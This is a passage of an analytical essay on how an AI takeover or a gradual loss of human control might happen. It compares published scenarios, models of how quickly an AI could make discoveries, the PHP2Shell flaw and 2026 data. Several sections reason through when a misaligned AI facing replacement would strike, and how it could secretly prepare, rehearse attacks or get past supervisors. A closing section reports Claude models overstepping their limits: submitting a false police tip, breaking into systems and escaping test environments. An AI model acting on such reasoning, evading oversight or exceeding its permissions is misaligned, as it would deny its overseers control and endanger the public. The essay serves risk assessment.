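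Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. As with gradual disempowerment, most of the people who contribute don't intend the result. But in Kasirzadeh's scenario, damage and fragility accumulate and leave no one in control, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account AI also takes over the functions that people lose.

### The scenarios compared

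| Scenario | Actor | What accumulates | Final stroke | Effect of one failure | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One superintelligence | Ability, then secret preparations | Yes | Fatal if people discover the plan early | Build-up and strike |
| Karnofsky | Many coordinating AIs | Copies, money, a safe base | Probably | Small, unless it is an early revolt | Build-up and strike |
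| Yudkowsky and Soares | One AI, Sable | Ability, helpers, human dependence | Yes | Fatal at first, less so after escape | Build-up and strike; nearly a single stroke if fast |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A succession of AIs | Trust, industry, weapons | Yes, after control is lost | Depends on the overseers in 2027, little later | Sequential, with accumulation at each step |
| Davidson and colleagues | A small group of people | Loyal AI systems or exclusive abilities | In two of three routes | Exposes every copy if the loyalty is secret | Build-up and strike, or salami tactics |
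| Christiano, second half | Many influence-seeking AIs | Influence and human dependence | A cascade, or none | A warning that people may or may not use | Disputed |
| Christiano, first half | None | Reliance on measurable goals | No | Lowers the total slightly | Cumulative, without a strategist |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None | Replacement of people by AI | No | Lowers the total slightly | Cumulative, without a strategist |
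| Kasirzadeh, perfect storm | Many, with no common aim | Damage and fragility | A triggering attack | Society partly recovers | Disputed |

Some of these rows are not AI takeovers in the strict sense, because people end up with the power in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios and nobody does in the perfect storm. They belong in the comparison because the same deployment of AI makes them possible, and because forecasts of AI catastrophe often include them.

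Kasirzadeh's categories don't match those in the last column. The main example of a decisive risk is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. As Kasirzadeh describes it, this AI gains computing power, uses it to gain more resources, and grows stronger with each cycle, which is a build-up. But the accumulative example ends in a planned attack. Kasirzadeh's distinction is mainly about whether the harm starts from one superintelligence or many weaker systems, and a weaker system can still be part of a sudden blow.

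Whether the attack in the perfect storm scenario is a single stroke or only a trigger depends on whether society would have collapsed without it. Kasirzadeh holds that in a fragile enough society, even a modest disturbance could start the collapse. If a solar storm would have done the same damage a month later, the attack affected only the timing. But simultaneous attacks on three continents are more than a modest disturbance. If the attackers waited for society to become fragile, they were using fragility that others had caused as the build-up to their own strike. The scenario doesn't identify the attackers, so either reading is possible.

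The second half of Christiano's essay is ambiguous for a different reason. The collapse is sudden and people can't recover from it, as after a successful single stroke. But each system follows its own strategy, and nobody chooses the date. Systems that defect too early lose their influence without stopping the others. If the systems could communicate and agree on when to defect, the scenario would become Karnofsky's.

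Karnofsky's ending is less clearly a single stroke than the essay's title suggests. The AIs might win by disabling most of the world's equipment at once, or by building more weapons than everyone else. In the second case, people could keep shutting down the AIs they caught, but they would lose the use of their own servers and robots while the AI headquarters kept growing. That would be a war of attrition, and the outcome would depend on the net rate of gains and losses.

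## Assessing AI scenarios that depend on one stroke

Few takeover scenarios skip the build-up, though the fast version of Sable comes close. To judge a scenario of that kind, an assessor has to decide whether an AI could take control before anyone could respond. Luuk breaks this leap into six linked conditions, in which "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
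2. It either has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest fast.
4. It turns that knowledge into control fast, for example over critical infrastructure.
5. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It uses this ability fast.

Luuk gives no probabilities for these conditions, and multiplying six estimates would give too low an answer. Conditions 2 and 3 amount to one requirement, because an AI can either have the knowledge already or learn it fast. Luuk also treats condition 5 as following from the ones before it, which leaves four requirements. If each has an even chance once the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is about 6%, compared with less than 2% for six requirements.

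These conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, but a slower one can happen without them. Evidence that one of them fails therefore counts against a sudden takeover, but a build-up followed by a strike remains as plausible as before.

### How much intelligence speeds up discovery

Luuk's main doubt is about acquiring knowledge fast. In the model, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, and its intelligence affects only which one it tests next. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are useful:

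chance that a test is useful = β + (1 − β) × r

One agent's speedup over another is the ratio of these chances. Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary agent, a ninefold gap. If half the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast, because the ordinary agent often succeeds by luck. If one in a hundred is useful, the superintelligence is 8.3 times as fast. As the problem gets harder, the speedup approaches nine but never exceeds it.

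Luuk then simulated agents exploring 100 hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Most scenarios added useless hypotheses, up to nine for every real one. A digital test took one unit of time and a physical test took 100. In two scenarios, ten important tests also required authorization, which made each take 20 times as long in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one. The table shows the average time an agent needed to make every discovery open to it.

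| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligence | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no useless hypotheses added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in hand, many useless hypotheses | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital research | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital research with authorization | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical research with authorization | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

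Luuk concludes that authorization slows a superintelligence disproportionately, because a superintelligence wastes little time on anything else. The delay is proportionally larger, but authorization added more time for the ordinary agent (56 units) than for the superintelligence (41). The superintelligence also finished sooner with authorization than the ordinary agent did without it. For a single stroke, the proportional delay matters less than whether the AI finishes before people react. If a digital test takes an hour, authorization increases the superintelligence's time from about ten hours to about two days, which helps only if someone is watching.

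The delays could be more or less useful in practice than in the simulation, where authorization only takes time. A real supervisor can refuse a request or raise the alarm, and a real AI may find a way around the supervisor.

The physical results are stronger evidence against a sudden takeover. If each physical test takes a month, the superintelligence needs about ten months and the ordinary agent more than seven years. Ten months is too long for a single stroke, though it would be fast for a gradual build-up.

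These figures depend on the model's assumptions. The ninefold limit comes from the β Luuk chose for the ordinary agent. When Luuk lowered it to 0.009, the limit rose to 100 and the speedup in physical research to 55. The model also fixes the time each test takes, which Luuk calls its strongest structural commitment, since a superintelligence might invent instruments that make later tests much faster. Each test gives only a yes or no, and the agents face no rivals. Luuk replies to some of these objections, arguing for instance that running tests in parallel allows more of them but often can't shorten a long one or remove the need to do some in order.

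Luuk accepts that the argument is weakest for purely digital routes, such as breaking into networks or manipulating financial systems, where an AI can test ideas at computer speed. If the AI can also get past every safeguard and act at once, controls on its access or knowledge come too late. Luuk therefore recommends that critical actions require a physical step, such as a hardware key or a second person's approval. Companies have a commercial reason to remove such steps, because they also slow down useful work.

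### How well AI already chooses experiments

Experiments can partly measure the gap between AI and human researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight open-ended problems in AI research to 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each problem under the same limits, and the best expert attempt set the standard.

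The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If the recent trend lasted another year, the lead over experts would grow to about 37 times. In Luuk's model, even a perfect agent can't be 37 times as fast as an ordinary one unless the ordinary one picks the best hypothesis less than 3% of the time. Such a lead would suggest either that experts choose experiments very badly or that the model leaves out something important, such as the fact that one well-designed experiment can provide information about many hypotheses at once.

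Other results in *TasteVal* give less support to a sudden leap. The quality of the models' final solutions has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found no components new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either. The problems were digital, with quick and reliable feedback, so the results are weak evidence about physical research.

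On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models without telling them how their work would be scored. This roughly halved the models' efficiency, with Opus 5.0 falling from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts were not tested this way. Still, this version is the closer analogy to a single stroke, because an attacker gets no score until it is too late to change the plan.

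### What no planner can predict

Intelligence can't remove all uncertainty, even from a computer experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and repeated 24 experiments nine times each to see how much the scores varied by chance. They estimate that a perfect predictor's error would still be at least a third as large as the error from guessing the previous score.

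*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues more generally that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so better measurement extends forecasts only logarithmically. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by about ten days, and a million times more precisely by about twenty. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Some uncertainty comes from atomic-scale effects that no instrument can eliminate.

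Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over a long period. They admit that it is still partly an open question how strongly chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain.

The argument matters more for single strokes than for accumulation. The statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its details are not, and a cumulative strategy depends only on the statistics. A single stroke can depend on a detail such as where one person is standing, as the plot against Hitler did. If a plan requires twenty independent conditions, and chance limits the probability of each to 98%, even a perfect planner has at most a 67% chance that all of them hold.

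In some chaotic systems even the statistics are unpredictable, because the system can settle into very different patterns depending on how it starts. An army on the day of a coup may be like this, since it can unite behind either side, and a small early event may determine which.

### Which replies turn the stroke into a build-up

Readers of the essay on the forum LessWrong, where it is titled *superintelligence is not omniscience*, objected that a capable planner doesn't need to predict everything. One pointed out that people cope with weather they can't forecast by preparing for whatever comes. Another thought that an AI asked for a plan would choose one that didn't rely on unpredictable events. These are good objections to the idea that chaos makes an AI harmless, but most ways an AI could cope with uncertainty involve doing more before the strike.

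An AI could prepare several ways to meet each condition its strike depends on. Each one needs its own access, money or helpers, which the AI has to gather without anyone noticing, so the plan becomes a build-up followed by a strike. If copies of the same AI carry out all the backups, they may all fail for the same reason.

**Rehearsal.** An AI could practise an attack on a private copy of the target's software. This might take only hours and leave no trace outside the AI's own computers, so the plan would stay close to a single stroke. The reactions of generals, companies and the public are much harder to rehearse in private, and small trials on real targets would add to the build-up before the stroke and might warn people.

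A rehearsal is also useful only to the extent that it resembles the real event. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring, the models made their own tests, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real scores poorly. Another model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a good result was luck. A planner that did the same could wrongly conclude from one successful rehearsal that its plan was reliable.

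A LessWrong reader compared a capable AI to an expert pinball player, who keeps the ball where the next shot is possible. If an AI reacted much faster than people, it could correct many mistakes before they understood what was happening. This is the best defence of the single-stroke scenario, because the AI could carry out its plan in many steps and still finish before its opponents could respond.

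But the AI would have to keep following events and responding to them, and another reader noted that opponents who react faster can cancel out its interventions. Automated defences might react fast enough even if people couldn't. Physical processes, such as troop movements or the spread of a disease, would also give people more time to respond. Securing servers and communications that would survive the first hours is also part of a build-up.

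**Overwhelming strength.** An AI could wait until it was so strong that bad luck hardly mattered. This is the most convincing answer to the problem of prediction, but an AI that did this would no longer depend on a single stroke at all.

If a scenario relies on long preparation to make the AI's strike reliable, an assessor shouldn't also assume that the strike would be as surprising as one made without preparation. When a scenario's defender answers every doubt about the strike by saying that the AI would have prepared, the assessor should ask what people could have seen during the preparation.

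### Whether a misaligned AI would run out of time

Waiting makes sense only if the AI expects to have enough time. Its makers may replace it, a rival AI may overtake it, or safeguards may improve faster than its chances of success. Rapid progress makes replacement a serious concern. On the four problems in Jaffe and Sherburn's harder test, Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 under the normal rules. At the current rate, a rival released six months later would be about four times as efficient.

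In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi calls the imminent development of superintelligence a threat to the power of everyone who isn't developing it. That argument is about people, but it would also apply to an AI that expected a stronger AI with different aims to be built.

The earlier calculation about waiting shows how this pressure could lead an AI to attack at poor odds. Suppose an AI's strike has a 5% chance of success today, this chance rises by one percentage point a month, and the AI faces a 10% risk of being replaced each month. The AI does best to strike once its chance of success reaches about 9%. If the monthly risk were only 2%, it would do best to wait until its chance reached about 49%. Frequent replacement may therefore lead to earlier and weaker attacks, but it could also prevent a strong attack that an AI would otherwise have made later.

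A closing window doesn't always give an AI a reason to strike, however:

- **Its aims may survive replacement.** In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has no need to hurry because it gets to design its successor.
- **It may not care about the distant future.** An AI that wants only to finish its current task gains little from taking over the world.
- **It may have better alternatives.** It could try to influence the training of its successor or escape to other computers, or it could reveal its aims and ask for a deal. Some of these would start a build-up, and none of them stakes everything on one attempt.
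- **Its chances may improve quickly.** People may give it more access every month, as they do with Agent-5.

An early strike is therefore most plausible from an AI that cares about what happens after it is gone, expects a successor with different aims, and thinks being replaced would be almost as bad as being defeated. An assessor can't safely assume that no AI will fit this description.

Even if each AI would probably fail, the overall risk of a takeover may not be low, because many AIs might try. But people would probably respond to the first failures by tightening their controls, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed. That response depends on the early failures being visible and small enough to recover from.

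### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI to analyse podcast interviews and found that one of the main points on which AI optimists and pessimists disagree is whether recovery is possible. They contrast the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new threat, as they have in the past. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance with an existential risk. A recent emergency shows how recovery works in cybersecurity, where an AI seeking power by digital means would probably begin.

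PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, another team used AI to help turn two flaws, both more than ten years old, into working attacks. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, although the code would have only the permissions of the PHP program itself, according to a security company quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

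The team reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the largest web hosts received fixes before the public release on 21 October. Accounts differ on how well the secret was kept. Whittaker thinks it was largely kept, while TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a broken embargo, an emergency scramble and websites that shut down as a precaution. Both could be right if word of the flaws leaked but working attacks did not spread. Amazon detected an attempted attack on 17 October, so at least one attacker was active before the release.

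Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out. But there was no initial wave of successful attacks, and Whittaker concluded "We got lucky", partly because the flaws were hard to exploit. The damage came later, and in late October the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed successful attacks (Jones 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). By mid-November, attackers were combining one of the flaws with others to enter networks through unpatched security devices, and in some cases they destroyed data (Jones 2026, *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways*). A week later, a new flaw reopened the same line of attack (Arghire 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

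The emergency makes the first part of a digital single stroke more plausible, because an attacker could use one shared flaw to enter thousands of systems. A program's age is not good evidence that it is safe, and neither is experts' belief that a bug in it is harmless. This somewhat supports the view that a superintelligence could find a way into any complex system. Luuk answers that the AI would still need to reach the flaw, exploit it, and gain decisive authority before anyone responded. Controlling a website gives an attacker far less power than controlling an army or a power grid.

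Parts of the defence were fast. The largest hosts could apply fixes early, and others could take their sites offline within hours without understanding the flaw. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP and whether the fix had been installed. Many servers were still vulnerable at the end of October.

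The small number of early attacks is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaws were. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the alarm was justified or an overreaction. The early fixes and shutdowns prevented some attacks, so we would expect a quiet first week both if the warning had worked and if the danger had been small from the start.

The case can't settle the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, because nobody was trying to seize power and most owners of a damaged website can restore it. It also provides little evidence about an attacker who finds a flaw first and keeps it secret. The defenders had months to prepare because the people who developed the attacks reported them. An AI saving such a flaw for a single stroke would give no warning, and operators would have to start by trying to find out which of their systems were affected.

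## Assessing AI scenarios that depend on accumulation

An AI that saves a software flaw for a single stroke needs the flaw to stay secret until it attacks. A gradual loss of human influence involves no such attack and doesn't depend on secrecy. Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) don't require anyone to predict how a general or a crowd will react, because many separate decisions to rely on AI add up whatever happens to any one of them. Neither scenario requires a superintelligence. But in both, the net change must keep going against human interests even after people have noticed and responded, for long enough to reach a critical point that nobody can see in advance.

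### A simple model of the net rate

Let x be the share of important decisions that AI makes. Each year, institutions hand over a share a of the decisions that people still make, and people take back a share r of those that AI makes:

yearly change in x = a × (1 − x) − r × x

The change reaches zero when x = a ÷ (a + r), so any steady rate of reversal keeps the accumulation below 100%. But people who make fewer decisions may also become less able to reclaim those they have handed over. If their rate of reversal shrinks in proportion to what they have handed over, x settles at a ÷ r instead, or rises towards 100% if r is no larger than a. The table uses invented rates, with institutions handing over 5% a year.

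| Initial yearly rate of reversal | Final AI share if the rate stays constant | Final AI share if the rate shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 33% | 50% |
| 6% | 45% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% | 100% |
| 2% | 71% | 100% |

If people take back decisions at a high rate, it hardly matters whether that rate shrinks, but if the rate is close to the rate of delegation, a small difference in how hard people resist can decide whether they keep half of the decisions or almost none. Disagreement about gradual scenarios is mostly about how fast people would reverse course, whether they would keep the ability to do so, and whether anyone could slow the handover.

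### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both papers for leaving out negative feedback, meaning responses that counteract a problem as it grows. In this model, that amounts to setting the rate of reversal close to zero. The papers' feedback loops only increase the risk, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Earlier technological upheavals met plenty of opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and strikes in the creative industries. The workers under threat are now often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

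People can also react before the harm arrives, as depositors do in a bank run. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. If many people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their response could then prevent it. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

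Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider resistance to the accumulating risk, but neither explains when it would succeed. Kasirzadeh draws the risk as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and mentions a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the process. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, though governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit et al. ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, answer "Not necessarily", and propose countermeasures.

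Jedlička's historical cases don't supply one either. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and mechanisation continued. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, that a gradual drift could go on for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that societies' past success at correcting themselves doesn't guarantee they could do so when AI is more capable than people. The critique shows that people would very likely resist, but gives little reason to think they would resist hard enough.

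### Why holding back may not work

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fall short mainly because of competition. They write that those who resist the pressure to automate "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

How soon that happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose human-run firms make up 90% of an economy and grow by 2% a year, while firms that leave decisions to AI make up the rest. If the AI-run firms grow by 6% a year, they will become the larger group in 57 years. At 12% this takes about 23 years, and at 22% about 12. A modest advantage would give voters and governments decades to respond, but a large one might give them less time than it takes to pass and enforce a major law.

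Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could cancel the advantage by taxing AI revenue and subsidising human work. They add that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it. A country that acts alone may also fall behind, so that the most powerful economies are those whose people have the least influence. The same pressure could operate even if AI replaced no one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, points out that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output drifted away from human values.

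Military rivalry might be used to limit delegation to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that commanders who compare people with faster and cheaper AI systems will tend to choose the AI, and proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. Each side has a selfish reason to want this, since an opponent's human officers can refuse a catastrophic order. The proposal would need some way to check whether people or AI systems were really giving the orders. Still, competition pushes towards delegation only under particular rules, and rivals sometimes have an interest in changing those rules.

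### Influence that people cannot win back

The other main reply to Jedlička is that resistance may come too late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic means of restoring it. An assessor who finds evidence of lost influence therefore still has to look for evidence that people permanently lack a realistic way to restore it.

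Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways people could lose the means to restore their influence. A government with automated forces and surveillance might detect unrest and stop it before it became dangerous. Companies that expect to automate a job also have less reason to train people for it, so the skills may fade before the job is automated. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a similar argument about public institutions. Once officials treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay, they delegate more to AI, people lose the ability to judge its decisions, and nobody is left who could contest them.

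Some responses would only move the problem. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. People would have money but would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. An assessor who counted only the recovered income would think the net rate had turned in people's favour, even though part of the loss had moved from the economy to politics.

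These mechanisms are plausible, and the automation of force is the most worrying, because it would remove the last resort of people who had already lost all other influence. But most of them apply late in the process. A hospital that handed its rota to an AI last year can still hire someone to write it. In a particular case, an assessor can ask who could take over the work next month and who has the authority to order it. If both questions have an answer, people can still recover that piece of influence.

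### Accidents and small choices

Lists of ways humanity might survive AI tend to leave out accumulation. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four: AI progress stops for technical reasons, society bans dangerous AI, AI systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people can reliably control them. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that this scheme assumes the risk is what Kasirzadeh calls decisive. If progress stopped tomorrow, companies and governments could keep installing existing AI in more places. A technical limit would therefore rule out a superintelligent attacker, but society could still gradually lose resilience.

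An accident is also less likely to prompt a ban in time. Vredenburgh compares this to banks that slowly reduced their cash reserves in the decades before a financial crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. The system looked sound until it was fragile enough for one shock to bring it down. After the crisis, central banks began to run stress tests, which simulate a shock and measure how well each bank would cope. Vredenburgh thinks societies need something similar for AI.

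Caution about single decisions doesn't solve this. Suppose each new use of AI adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, and a government forbids anything that adds more than 1%. It will approve every use, and after 500 of them the total risk is about 5%. To prevent this, the government would have to judge all 500 together, but the precautionary principle doesn't specify how many decisions to group, and each use looks worthwhile on its own. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge each decision separately, as they mostly have with climate change. That seems right as a default expectation, although regulators do sometimes cap a total, as with limits on a country's emissions.

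### AI use, incomes and votes in 2026

People are using more AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with the 800 million that Tech.eu reported for ChatGPT in October 2025. Google's Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in a year, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). These are gross figures, like the tonnage sunk in a submarine campaign, and they count someone who asks for a recipe the same way as a company that lets AI choose its suppliers. Some users probably gain influence, as when a tenant is in a stronger position after using a chatbot to understand a lease.

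Labour's share of income is more relevant to the gradual scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues propose it as one measure of human influence, because workers can withhold their labour. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

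There are several reasons not to blame AI for much of this yet:

- The US share had been drifting down since about 2000, long before companies could buy AI that writes or programs.
- Gross income includes the wear on equipment, and AI chips lose their value quickly. The boom in building data centres can therefore lower labour's share without replacing a single worker.
- If AI were already doing a large part of people's work, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) shows growth at the low end of its range over the past two years.

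The figure also can't be compared with the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues give as labour's stable share over the past century. Their measure includes part of what self-employed people earn, and this difference in definition accounts for most of the apparent ten-point fall. Income that workers lose goes mainly to shareholders, who are also people, so a falling labour share is evidence that power is moving between groups of people, but only weak evidence that people as a whole are losing it. Kulveit and colleagues would add more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised.

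The clearest resistance so far came at the US elections of 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, most of which went against the industry. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The expansion of AI itself provoked this early, peaceful resistance, which is the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios.

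The near-sweep is not a reliable measure of national opinion, though, because opponents tend to force a vote where they expect to win. The same selection effect distorts the success rate of coups. Opponents complained mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so a company that paid for its own power and water might win some of them over without giving up any control. A developer can also build in the next county. To judge the effect on the net rate, an assessor would need to know how much planned capacity the votes cancelled and how much they only moved.

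The Allies could compare tons of shipping built with tons sunk, but these votes and the growth in users have no common unit, so one can't be subtracted from the other. For AI, the evidence supports a more limited judgement. Reliance is growing fast, and resistance has begun, but so far resistance has slowed construction in particular places more than it has reversed any use of AI.

### A false tip to the police

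Gradual scenarios also depend on people missing small failures or not acting on them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a series of unintended actions on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it found a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

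The police first heard about the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, and found it among the site's spam, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip did little harm because it had never reached an investigator, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

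Outsiders had missed more serious incidents too. In July, Fortune (2026) described earlier tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. One model uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. None of the affected organisations noticed before Anthropic told them. Anthropic itself had to search hard, judging by the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If an automated monitor had wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of those transcripts, staff would have had to read about 4,800 false alarms to find the few real cases.

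Anthropic responded once it knew. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a person, and a search of recent test transcripts for such escapes. Neither was designed for a model that was allowed on the web and filled in the wrong form. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, and said it was changing Claude's training.

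That is a strong response to a tip that a spam filter had already dealt with, and it counts against the idea that people simply absorb small failures. But Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some of the incidents came from the company's everyday use of Claude, which the suspension of internet access for evaluations doesn't cover. After the earlier incidents, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing or pausing some work, and added, "But neither is stopping."

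An assessor can learn as much from the delay before a response as from the response itself. If a fault causes ten small incidents a month and the first correction takes 81 days, about 27 incidents will have happened by then. That is tolerable when each is as minor as a false tip, but much less tolerable if the number of AI agents at work is doubling every few months.

These incidents are mainly evidence about scenarios in which AI systems break rules. They are weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, which consists mostly of changes that somebody approved. A monitor can look for a model that submits a forbidden form, but it has no violation to flag when a manager lets the model handle all the forms.

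### When the same model is everywhere

Human societies have survived many failures because their parts tended to fail separately. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's resilience to the variety among these parts. Copies of one AI model reduce that variety because they share blind spots.

Correlation between AI systems can make an accumulation more or less likely to succeed, depending on how likely it would be to succeed if the systems were independent. Suppose 1,000 public offices each use AI, and people lose effective control of the government if the AI in more than 200 offices drifts away from what the public wants. The table compares offices whose systems drift independently with offices that all use one model, so that either all the systems drift or none do.

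| Chance that any one office drifts | Chance of losing control, independent systems | Chance of losing control, one model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost zero | 10% |
| 30% | Almost 100% | 30% |

If each office's AI system has an independent 10% chance of drifting, about 100 offices go wrong and the government copes. If every office uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that they all go wrong together. At 30%, the single model is safer, because independent drift would almost certainly cause more failures than the government can handle, while the single model has a 70% chance of causing none. Anyone who thinks AI systems usually behave well should therefore worry more about uniformity than someone who expects most of them to drift. Real copies of a model would fall between full independence and full uniformity, since offices give them different instructions and data.

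Replacing the model changes the odds again. If every office switches to each new version, and each version has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the next 20 versions has one. The damage depends on how quickly someone finds the flaw.

Uniformity also makes a flaw easier to find and fix. A developer can correct or withdraw every copy at once, much as Anthropic cut off internet access for every internal evaluation after finding a limited number of incidents. Anthropic could do that because it can manage without live web access for a while. A government that ran its tax offices, courts and hospitals on one model might find a flaw just as quickly but be unable to switch the model off.

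Different models don't always fail independently either. Several Claude models reached the open internet in the earlier incidents because the same outside partner had made a mistake in building their test environments. Competition can be a shared cause on a larger scale, by pushing companies with quite different AI systems to remove people from the same jobs. The differences between countries that Jedlička emphasises would work against this. A country that had kept people in those jobs would still have staff who knew how to do them, and it could help others recover, unless competition had already forced it to remove those people too.
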